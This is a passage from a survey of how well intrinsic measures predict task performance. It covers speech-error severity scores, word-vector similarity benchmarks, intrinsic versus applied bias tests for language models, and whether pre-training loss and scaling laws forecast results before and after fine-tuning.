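*SITAR*, by Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), is a small neural network that rates how much an error changes the situation a speaker describes or wants to bring about. It distinguishes errors that affect only the wording, errors that affect understanding but not the intended outcome, and errors that change the outcome. Large language models supplied the ratings for its 12,347 training examples, but the finished network runs without them, so it needs little compute and its scores are repeatable.

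Lu and colleagues found that SITAR's scores improved with larger versions of the same recogniser, as WER generally does. In a controlled test, its ranking of errors agreed with the severity labels in 84 percent of comparisons. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted a model's prediction as a vote on the final label when the two human annotators disagreed, and they also used model predictions to help select the 30 test sentences. They did not measure whether SITAR predicts success on any downstream task, although its categories refer to outcomes.

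Language models can also judge each error directly. Ellis and colleagues used 248 of their labelled pairs to refine a prompt automatically, then gave the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the remaining 50 pairs, the model matched the final labels 90 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. The two clinicians' own first labels matched the final ones in 94 and 80 percent of cases, but the clinicians had an advantage because they had settled the final labels together. Of the replacements discussed here, this one has been checked most closely against expert judgement of harm. But 50 pairs is a small test, and the result depends heavily on the model. With the same prompt, GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.46 and Llama 3.1 8B had 0.14. Model judges can also differ widely from human raters when they assess whole conversations. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* reports that, on one measure of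 telecom agents, people gave an average score of 0.84 and GPT-5 gave 0.49.

The edited voice commands provide the most direct comparison of several such scores. Wang, Su and Xiong trained simple statistical models to predict which edits would make the agent fail, adding one kind of information at a time. They measured success as the probability that a model ranks a harmful edit above a harmless one, which is 0.50 for guessing. Models that used the amount and type of editing and the length and source of the request scored 0.62. Adding a semantic distance raised the score to 0.68, and adding a version of WER weighted by meaning raised it to 0.70. It rose to 0.73 with information on whether the edit touched a word that mattered for the action, and to 0.78 with that word's type, such as a number, name or negation. The last two additions require knowing the correct transcript and action in advance,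 so they can help developers analyse errors but cannot warn a user while the agent is running.

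## Tests of word vectors and bias, and behaviour in applications

Researchers had to test the quality of word vectors indirectly because there is no correct version to compare them with, as there is for a transcript. For years, they mostly used a test that predicted performance in applications poorly.

A word vector, or embedding, represents a word as a list of numbers, often 100 to 300 of them. Software such as word2vec learns the vectors from a large body of text, adjusting them until each word's vector helps to predict the words around it. "Monday" and "Tuesday" appear near similar words, so they end up with similar vectors, and a program can apply what it has learned about one to the other. Much of the language software of the 2010s used such vectors as input.

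The usual test starts with pairs of words that people have rated for similarity. For each pair, the tester computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The tester then ranks the pairs by cosine and uses Spearman's correlation to compare this ranking with the human one. A ranking that puts "cup" and "mug" first, "cup" and "coffee" next and "cup" and "cucumber" last would match most people's ranking exactly.

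### Similarity benchmarks and tagging

Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, checked whether this score predicts anything. They trained word2vec on 3.8 billion words of English and changed only the context window, which is the number of words on each side that the software takes into account. Nine windows, from 1 word to 30, gave nine sets of vectors. The researchers scored these on ten similarity benchmarks, two of which are subsets of a third. They then fed the vectors to a small neural network that performed three tagging tasks:

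- labelling each word's part of speech
- chunking, which means marking off short phrases such as "the late flight"
- recognising the names of people, places and organisations

The network could not alter the vectors as it learned, so differences in its results came from the vectors themselves. These are the Spearman correlations between each main benchmark and each task:

| Benchmark | Chunking | Names | Parts of speech |
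|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| MTurk-287 | −0.57 | −0.29 | −0.50 |
| Rare Word | −0.57 | −0.29 | −0.50 |
| YP-130 | −0.82 | −0.93 | −0.50 |
| MC-30 | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.90 |
| WordSim-353 | −0.90 | −0.75 | −0.88 |
| MEN | −0.98 | −0.83 | −0.97 |

For six of the eight benchmarks, choosing the top-scoring vectors would have been worse than choosing at random. SimLex-999 predicted performance on all three tasks well, although the vectors scored lowest on it.

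Chiu and colleagues think the reason is that most benchmarks mix up similarity of meaning with relatedness of topic. MEN gives high ratings both to "stair" and "staircase", which mean nearly the same thing, and to "rain" and "storm", which merely belong to the same topic. SimLex-999 gives high ratings only to words that are alike in meaning. Training with a wide window makes word vectors reflect topic. In "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", a wide window around "discovers" includes "telescope", while a window of one word on each side contains only "scientist" and "star", which reveal more about the grammatical role of "discovers". Taggers rely on information about grammatical roles, so they did best with the narrowest window, while most benchmarks gave higher scores to wide ones.

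The researchers checked this explanation on the two subsets of WordSim-353. As the window grew, the score rose from 0.54 to 0.65 on the related pairs but only from 0.75 to 0.78 on the similar pairs. These results partially support the explanation at best, because a narrow window should have scored higher on the similar pairs.

The extreme correlations are also largely due to the design, which varied only the window size. Most scores rose or fell fairly steadily with it, so each correlation mainly shows whether two scores moved in the same direction. The practical losses were modest. From the best to the worst vectors, part-of-speech tagging accuracy fell from 96.9 to 95.3 percent, and the chunking score fell from 91.4 to 86.0.

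### Other tasks and another way of scoring

Blair, Merhav and Barry (2016), in *Automated Generation of Multilingual Clusters for the Evaluation of Distributed Representations*, built an intrinsic test in which word vectors are used to pick the odd one out of a group, such as an ice hockey team among basketball teams. They ran it on vectors that Schnabel and colleagues had already tested in two applications, sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable) and phrase chunking. The correlation between scores on the new test and performance was above 0.97 for sentiment analysis, but weak or absent for phrase chunking.

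Blair and colleagues expected this, because their test concerns meaning and chunking depends on grammar. However, scores on their test agreed more closely with scores on grammatical word analogies than with scores on analogies about meaning, which doesn't fit that explanation.

Wang, Kuo and Li (2022), in *Just Rank*, argued that the fault lay largely in the scoring. A similarity benchmark rewards vectors for putting every pair in the right order, including pairs with little in common, while most applications only need similar words to be close together and other words to be farther away. Their alternative, EvalRank, keeps the quarter of pairs that people rated most similar. For each pair, it ranks about 22,000 words by their closeness to the first word and notes the position of the second. If m is the number of pairs, the score is the mean reciprocal rank,

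MRR = (1/m) Σ 1/rankᵢ,

so a partner in first place counts as 1 and one in fourth place as 1/4.

Across 38 sets of word vectors, EvalRank scores had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy on one sentiment task. The best of the nine similarity benchmarks reached 0.82, and WordSim-353 only 0.42. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, EvalRank's correlation was 0.61, lower than the 0.71 of the older MEN benchmark. On paraphrase detection, EvalRank's correlation was 0.26.

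The clearest evidence about scoring comes from tests of vectors for whole sentences. Scores calculated in the ordinary way from one set of human ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with accuracy on film reviews. EvalRank scores, which used only the most similar pairs from the same ratings, had a correlation of 0.83. The weak correlation evidently came from how the benchmark turned the ratings into a score, not from the ratings themselves.

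About half of the ten word-level tasks involved sentiment or opinion, and none was a tagging task like those Chiu and colleagues used. SimLex-999 did not stand out in this larger comparison, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.68. Its success in 2016 may therefore have depended on the choice of tagging tasks, or on varying only the window size. Rogers, Hosur Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky considered the search for one general-purpose test unsuccessful so far. Their paper *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance* instead related 21 properties of vectors, such as a tendency to have synonyms as nearest neighbours, to performance on 14 tasks.

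### Bias inside a model and bias in use

Word vectors also pick up social stereotypes from text, and researchers measure these with the same cosines. The best-known method is the Word Embedding Association Test of 2017. Suppose X is a list of men's names, Y a list of women's names, A a list of words about careers and B a list of words about family. For any name w, let s(w) be its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B. The bias score, which *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) applies to models that connect images and text, is an effect size:

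d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

A positive d means that the men's names are closer to the career words. Later tests used probabilities instead of cosines. StereoSet, for example, measures how often a language model gives a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as "The Iranian man might be a terrorist individual", than to the same sentence with a word that goes against the stereotype, such as "hardworking".

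An application is biased when some groups get worse results from it than others. One measure is unequal error rates. For example, a filter for toxic comments might block harmless comments more often when they mention one religion than another. Another is unequal treatment, which researchers test by submitting two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

Early findings conflicted on whether bias scores from tests of word vectors predict bias in applications. In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the two across hundreds of trained models and found no correlation that held across settings, but Jin and colleagues reported the same year that biases did carry over to applications.

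Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues extended the comparison to 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022). They used three intrinsic tests: one based on cosines, one based on word probabilities, and StereoSet. To measure bias in use, they counted false alarms by toxicity and hate-speech detectors built on each model. They also had models continue Wikipedia sentences about different groups, and used classifiers to rate the continuations for toxicity, sentiment and stereotypes. For each measure, they calculated how much the score varied across groups defined by gender, race or religion. If intrinsic tests predict bias in use, models with large group differences on those tests should also have large differences in use.

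Of the 24 correlations between the cosine and probability tests and toxicity and sentiment in applications, 13 were negative and the highest was 0.73. StereoSet had no significant correlations with stereotypes in generated text.

Cao and colleagues then looked for mismatches that might be hiding a real link. Some of the applications concerned toxicity, so they replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in the cosine test with toxic and non-toxic ones. They recalculated some scores using only the groups that both tests covered, and gave models opening sentences from StereoSet instead of Wikipedia. They also removed opening sentences about religion that were hostile or stereotyped.

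| Correction | Application measure | Correlation before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic words in the cosine test | Toxicity of generated text, gender | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Toxic words in the cosine test | Hate-speech detector, race | −0.05 | 0.49 |
| Same groups in both tests | Stereotypes in generated text, race | −0.18 | 0.08 |
| Same source of sentences | Stereotypes in generated text, race | −0.18 | 0.02 |
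| Hostile sentences removed | Sentiment of generated text, religion | −0.42 | 0.11 |

Each correction raised the correlation, but most corrected values are still low. The exception, 0.91, suggests that an intrinsic test can work when it measures the same harm as the application. Toxic words also made the cosine test worse at predicting sentiment. For race, the correlation between the two fell from 0.67 to −0.18.

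Only 12 of the 19 models were suitable for generating text, and with so few models, a correlation below about 0.58 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The study therefore found no dependable link but could not rule one out. Measures of bias in use can also be unstable. When the researchers raised GPT-2's temperature, a setting that makes its output more varied, the share of negative sentences rose from 4.6 to 15.6 percent.

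### Chat models

With chat models, the term "intrinsic" has spread from measures of a model's internals to tests of its answers, as Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) describe in *Bias in Language Models*. They argue that it is more useful to contrast realistic use with "trick tests", which are contrived questions designed to draw out a stereotype. The most popular trick test is the Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ. Many of its questions are about two people and give too little information to choose between them, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. BBQ was once clearly a downstream test, but it serves as an intrinsic one when people use it to predict how a model will treat job applicants.

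Lum and colleagues compared models' bias on three trick tests about gender and occupation with bias in the bedtime stories, user profiles and English exercises that the same models wrote. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one had the least bias on every trick test. It had the least bias in only two of the nine comparisons based on realistic writing, while a size picked at random would be expected to have the least bias in three. Results from the realistic tasks also hardly agreed with one another.

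Those models are old, but the gap persists in newer ones. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. On BBQ, all ten models appeared nearly unbiased, scoring between −0.01 and 0.01, where 0 means no bias. In a hiring test that required a choice between equally qualified men and women, scores ranged from −0.83 to 0.06, with negative values favouring women. GPT-5.2 scored 0.00 on BBQ and −0.62 in hiring. When the models wrote descriptions of people in various jobs, the bias ran the other way, following the usual male stereotypes, and averaged 0.57.

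The rankings hardly agreed. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, was 0.07 across eight of the tests, while random rankings would average 0.12. Some of this disagreement is noise, because each test had only 12 to 40 questions and the models were similar, so their scores covered a narrow range. Guey and colleagues therefore added six weaker models. Several tests then became more consistent from one half of their questions to the other, but agreement between tests stayed at chance level. This favours their view that the tests measure different things. However, they had rebuilt all ten tests themselves, and the hiring test, with 12 questions, was far from a real recruitment process. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) also found that widely used methods ranked the same models differently.

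BBQ may partly measure something other than bias. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. *StereoTales* (2026), a multilingual study of stories written by language models, reports harmful stereotypes across models and developers despite near-perfect results on older fairness tests.

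Even the direction of the gap is uncertain. For *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI gave seven models about 45,000 prompts in seven formats. They argue that safety training suppresses stereotypes on obvious bias tests and leaves them intact elsewhere. But in their most obvious test, where models had to give authority or resources to one group or another, 98 percent of the answers were stereotyped, compared with 82 percent for sentence completion. In the study by Guey and colleagues, forced choices mostly went against the stereotype. The two studies used different models, groups and wording, and either result alone would misrepresent forced-choice decisions in general.

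An intrinsic score can also overstate the harm. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some typical of the country's elite. In the association test, each model divided 100 points among possible backgrounds, such as more and less prestigious universities. In the decision test, it scored 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with an elite surname and with a common one, and nothing else changed.

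Gemini 3.6 Flash rated elite surnames 62 points higher for high status than common ones, but its decisions for the two groups differed by only a hundredth of a point. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations, at 7 points, but the largest effect on decisions when measured in standard deviations, at less than 0.1. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

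This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because no model's decisions changed much, which left almost no variation to predict. The study does show that a strong association need not lead to unequal decisions when a model has clear evidence about each candidate. It can't show whether associations would predict discrimination where discrimination is common.

### The case for intrinsic bias tests

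Defenders of intrinsic tests reply that most of these comparisons change too many things at once. Delobelle and colleagues blamed the conflicting results of early studies on incompatible measures, and Orgad and colleagues suggested that better-designed intrinsic tests could predict bias in applications more reliably.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried to remove the problem in *Bias after Prompting* by using the same sentences and the same measure before and after prompting. In each sentence, "he" or "she" could refer to either of two people, such as a physician and a secretary. The intrinsic test compared the probabilities the model gave to each occupation as the next word. The downstream test presented the sentence as a multiple-choice question, sometimes with worked examples. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers calculated how much more often the model chose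 it for "he" than for "she".

Sivakumar and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.94 between the two sets of results in all four models they tested. On questions from BBQ, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. They conclude that it is dangerous to assume a model's original biases stop mattering once someone adapts it with a prompt.

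They tested something narrower than the earlier studies did, because each point in their correlation is an occupation within one model. The correlation shows that a model which links nurses with women before prompting still does so afterwards, but not that intrinsic scores rank models correctly. The averages for the four models give a little evidence about ranking. Llama 3 70B had the least bias both before prompting and after prompting with examples, so choosing a model by its intrinsic score would have led to the least biased one. But Llama 3 8B went from the most biased of the four to the second least biased. The downstream task was also a contrived question about a pronoun, which Lum and colleagues would count as a trick test.

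How a model is adapted to its task may explain some of the disagreement. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) contrasts the weak links found in some studies of retrained models with the stronger links found in work on prompting and text generation. Retraining could plausibly weaken the link to an earlier score because it changes the model, which prompting does not do. Most people now adapt chat models by prompting, so the older negative results are less relevant to those models. However, the surname study used only prompts and still found no reliable link.

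Another defence, which doesn't depend on prediction, is that a model can reinforce a stereotype by always making the engineer in its stories a man, even if it would judge a woman's job application fairly. Abdullah X accepts that such representational harm can matter in its own right, and objects only to treating an association score as evidence of discrimination in decisions.

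## Language-model loss and performance on tasks

Developers of language models rely heavily on an intrinsic score called loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives the usual formula for the average over a text of T tokens,

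L = −(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

and defines perplexity as exp(L).

Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the average loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Loss and perplexity always rank models in the same order on the same text.

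Loss is easy to measure because the text itself supplies the right answers. Developers only need validation text, which is text kept out of training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) write in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that developers use this loss to monitor training and compare models, partly because testing a model on everything people might do with it is so difficult. Loss also changes smoothly during training, while small models' scores on hard tasks may stay at the level of guessing for a long time.

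### Forecasting in two steps

Loss also falls predictably as models grow, so developers can use it to plan expensive training runs. The usual formula, or scaling law, is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. Developers train a series of small models, find the constants that fit their losses best, and calculate the loss of a much larger model.

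Even fitting a scaling law can fail if too few training settings are tried. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They saw no law when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. Small models need this wider search because they are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model.

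A second formula converts the loss into a task score. Forecasters often use a logistic curve,

score = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))),

in which b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at which it has gained half of that, and k sets the steepness. Because scores rise as loss falls, k is negative. Take an imaginary multiple-choice test with b = 25, a = 60, L₀ = 2.0 and k = −8. Lowering the loss from 2.6 to 2.4 raises the score by only 2 points, from 25 to 27. Lowering it from 2.0 to 1.8 raises the score by 20 points, from 55 to 75. A developer whose small models all have losses above 2.4 sees an almost flat line and can hardly guess where it will turn upwards.

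Some forecasters therefore replace the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to the task's own questions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews this and other methods. The loss on correct answers is directly connected to success, because a model whose total loss on an answer is ℓ gives that answer a probability of exp(−ℓ). A loss of 0.69, for example, means a probability of one half. The loss on general text lacks this direct connection because it averages over all kinds of documents, mostly unrelated to the task.

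### Models on a single curve

The best-known evidence that general loss predicts task scores comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of each model, or checkpoint, and tested it on 12 sets of tasks, including general knowledge, reading comprehension, school mathematics and exams.

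The Spearman correlations between loss and score ran from −0.80 to −0.996, negative because a lower loss is better. They were this strong partly because the checkpoints ranged from barely trained models to finished ones. A more informative result is that the three model sizes fell on the same curve. At a loss of about 2.0, for example, checkpoints of different sizes had indistinguishable scores on general-knowledge questions. Du and colleagues then trained 28 smaller models from scratch on between 33 and 500 billion tokens, and these mostly fell on common curves too. A small model trained for a long time and a larger one trained briefly did about equally well if their losses were equal.

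On four of the 12 sets, two of exam questions and two of school mathematics, every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to climb. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer. Du and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that models assigned to the correct exam answers, and it began to rise at about the same loss. The improvement could not have been predicted from the scores of models with losses above 2.2. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens), because both affect the size of the loss.

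Du and colleagues kept the training data, the tokenizer and the basic design of the model the same. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test which of these have to stay the same. For each way of training a model, they plotted a curve of loss on validation text against loss on the correct answers to tasks. They then changed one factor, retrained the models, and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve.

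Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from one collection of text moved it a little. Changing the tokenizer usually made a minor difference, once the researchers measured loss per byte of text to make the figures comparable. Switching from Llama, which uses the common transformer design, to Mamba, which works quite differently, had little effect, as did changing the model's size, the length of text it could process at once or the settings of the training algorithm. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models with the same training data and similar losses will perform similarly on tasks.

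However, they measured performance on tasks as a loss, not as the share of questions answered correctly. Mamba never did better than chance on one set of science questions, yet its losses on those questions followed the curve as closely as elsewhere. The study therefore links general loss to task loss, but not to correct answers. *Small-Scale Experiments* nevertheless relies on this result, which it calls the "perplexity-capability correspondence", to argue that researchers can compare model designs by loss alone if the data stay fixed.

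### Equal loss without equal ability

Models with equal losses can also perform differently on tasks, and Liu and colleagues deliberately produced some that do. Their simplest example uses strings of matching brackets with one bracket hidden. A model can predict the hidden bracket by counting the opening and closing brackets to see which kind is missing, or by using a large collection of random features, which amounts to memorising the possible strings. Both methods predict perfectly and so reach the lowest possible loss, but only counting helps with the new task of measuring how unbalanced an arbitrary string of brackets is.

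In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained models on text from artificial sources, such as a randomly generated grammar. They knew the true probability of every token, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until their loss was close to it. To measure what the models had learned, they either trained a simple classifier (a linear probe) on each model's internal representations or trained the whole model further on the downstream task.

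Task accuracy kept rising with longer training after the loss had levelled off. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percent on text from three artificial sources. In a third comparison, the researchers changed the training algorithm. The tasks in the table involve identifying hidden grammatical categories at different places in a sentence.

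| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil later use | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of exact probabilities has the lowest possible loss by construction, but it did worst on both tasks. It contains only predictions, while a trained model also has internal representations that a classifier can use.

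Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the model's parameters change slightly. On a further task, the deliberately spoiled model had an accuracy of 50.2 percent, compared with 55.7 percent for the ordinary model, and was more than twice as sharp (the opposite of flat). They also proved that ordinary training tends to drift towards flatter solutions after the loss reaches its minimum, which would explain why extra training helped.

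The figures in the table exaggerate the gaps a developer is likely to see, because nobody would deliberately train a model to do badly on later tasks. The gaps from longer training and larger size are more realistic, but they come from simple artificial text on which models can get close to the minimum loss. Du and colleagues reply that real language models are far from that minimum, and that their own results concern models used through prompts, while Liu and colleagues trained theirs further for each task. The second point also limits the case for using loss to predict task performance, because developers normally train chat models further before releasing them.

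### Predicting results after fine-tuning

After pre-training, the long first stage of training, a language model can be fine-tuned, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to instructions. A developer who picks the pre-trained model with the lowest loss assumes it will still be the best after fine-tuning.

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested that assumption on 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model with different training data and pre-training objectives. They fine-tuned all the versions on three types of task. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs, they then checked whether various scores from before fine-tuning correctly predicted which model would do better afterwards. Guessing would be right half the time. The last three predictors in the table are the pre-trained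 models' scores on each type of task, with one or five worked examples in the prompt.

| Predictor | Common sense | Questions with documents supplied | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Perplexity on missing passages | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Score on common sense | 57.3% | 56.9% | 52.5% |
| Score with documents supplied | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |
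| Score from memory | 43.7% | 44.7% | 46.7% |

Ordinary perplexity picked the wrong model in two pairs out of three, so choosing the model with the higher perplexity would have worked better. The study's design probably explains much of this. Some models were trained to predict the next token, which is what ordinary perplexity measures, while others were trained to fill in missing passages, which earlier research had found to be good preparation for fine-tuning. The result is a good reason not to use perplexity to compare models with different kinds of pre-training, but it doesn't show that lower perplexity is a bad sign among models all trained to predict the next token.

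Pre-trained models' scores on a task were not always a reliable guide to their performance on it after fine-tuning. When models answered questions from memory, the one with the higher score before fine-tuning also did better on the same questions afterward only 46.7 percent of the time. Zeng and colleagues then trained a classifier to combine all five predictors, and it identified the better model about 75 percent of the time. Most of its mistakes would matter little, because it was least accurate on pairs of models with similar results.

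Comparing models that differ only in the length of pre-training avoids the problem of mixed training methods. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model's task scores rose steadily with more training. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions, and about 2 percent worse on science questions, than the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion. It scored about the same as the fine-tuned checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

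To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise raised the perplexity of longer-trained models more. Extra training therefore improves a model but also makes it more fragile, and beyond some point the damage from any later change outweighs the improvement. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect as noise. The OLMo checkpoints all came from one run in which the learning rate changed over time, so that change could have explained the earlier result. The researchers ruled this out by training each small model through its own full learning-rate schedule.

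The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the smaller model began to get worse at around 2,500. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, so ratios of this order do occur in practice. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports the explanation. Models trained with its pre-training method, which favours flat solutions, lost 31 percent less of their earlier ability when fine-tuned on mathematics.

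Pre-training settings can also cause loss and later performance to diverge. One such setting, weight decay, shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step, and developers commonly set it to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with different weight decay values, fine-tuned them, and compared the value that gave the lowest loss with the value that gave the best results on six reasoning tasks.

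| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best value for loss | Best value after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Choosing the weight decay by loss would have led to the wrong value in four cases out of five. In the last row, weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064, but the two models with higher losses did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues think that stronger weight decay leaves a model with tidier internal representations, which are easier to adapt. In support of this, a simple classifier predicted the topic or sentiment of a text more accurately from these models' representations.

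Lower loss still tended to go with better results in these experiments, though each comparison included at most ten models. The two criteria selected the same value only for the largest model. Han and colleagues accept that for very large models with long training, a markedly lower loss may matter more than adaptability.

The training algorithm also matters. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares Muon, a newer algorithm, with AdamW, which is widely used. Muon reached a lower pre-training loss, but beyond a certain amount of pre-training data, the AdamW models performed better after fine-tuning. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that training settings hardly mattered, but they tested models without fine-tuning them, so the two results need not conflict. According to the paper on Muon and AdamW, the reversal should not occur when the fine-tuning data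 closely resemble the pre-training data, since fine-tuning then amounts to more pre-training.

Tests of behaviour can also fail to predict how a model will perform after further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed only in the last data they saw before fine-tuning. After identical fine-tuning, the versions closely matched in general ability, in following instructions and in refusing requests, but they diverged after a further round of identical training. Compressing a model after training can also make predictions from perplexity unreliable, as *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) found for questions about financial figures.

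### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

A forecast also needs a regular relation between loss and task performance, and many tasks do not have one. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that performance scales reliably. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, closely fit the simple curve that forecasters assume. On the other 28, as loss fell, scores got worse, rose and then dropped, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

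Loss may still be informative about some of the tasks outside the 39 percent. A task on which scores rise suddenly below some loss, like the exams that Du and colleagues used, counts as irregular because nobody can extrapolate from the flat part, but loss may rank models well once they are past that point. The 39 percent figure also depends on which tasks and models the earlier study included.

Lourie, Hu and Cho also showed how much comparisons of training data depend on the validation text. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, which mixes web pages with books, code and other sources, to see which had better task scores at a given loss. They measured the loss either on C4 or on code in 100 programming languages. The tasks included HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most likely continuation of a description, and CoQA, in which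 it answers questions about a passage in the form of a conversation.

| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference | C4 looks better |
| CoQA | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

Both columns use the same models and task scores. A likely reason for the change is that RedPajama contains more code, so models trained on it have a lower loss on code without being any better at answering questions about a story. At the same loss on code, a model trained on C4 would then tend to answer those questions better. No validation text is neutral, because any text resembles some training datasets more than others.

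The trend between loss and task performance can differ between studies even when the task and validation text are the same. Ten tasks appeared in both a study by Gadre and colleagues and a later one by Magnusson and colleagues, and three of them showed visibly different trends. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the later study showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The same restriction of range weakens correlations among the best few translation systems.

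### Forecasts that use more than average loss

Two models can have the same average loss and differ in which tokens they predict well. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to use that information by training a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast how a language model's task scores would develop during the rest of its training. NeuNeu receives the probabilities the language model gave to 256,000 individual tokens and the model's task scores from the first fifth of training.

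On 66 tasks, NeuNeu's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, against 3.56 for logistic curves. It also correctly predicted which of two models would end up better 76.6 percent of the time, against 63.7 percent for the curves. The logistic curves did worse even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true loss at each later point of training instead of a forecast. NeuNeu remained fairly accurate on model families that were not in its training data, while the logistic curves' error was about four times as large on those families as on the others.

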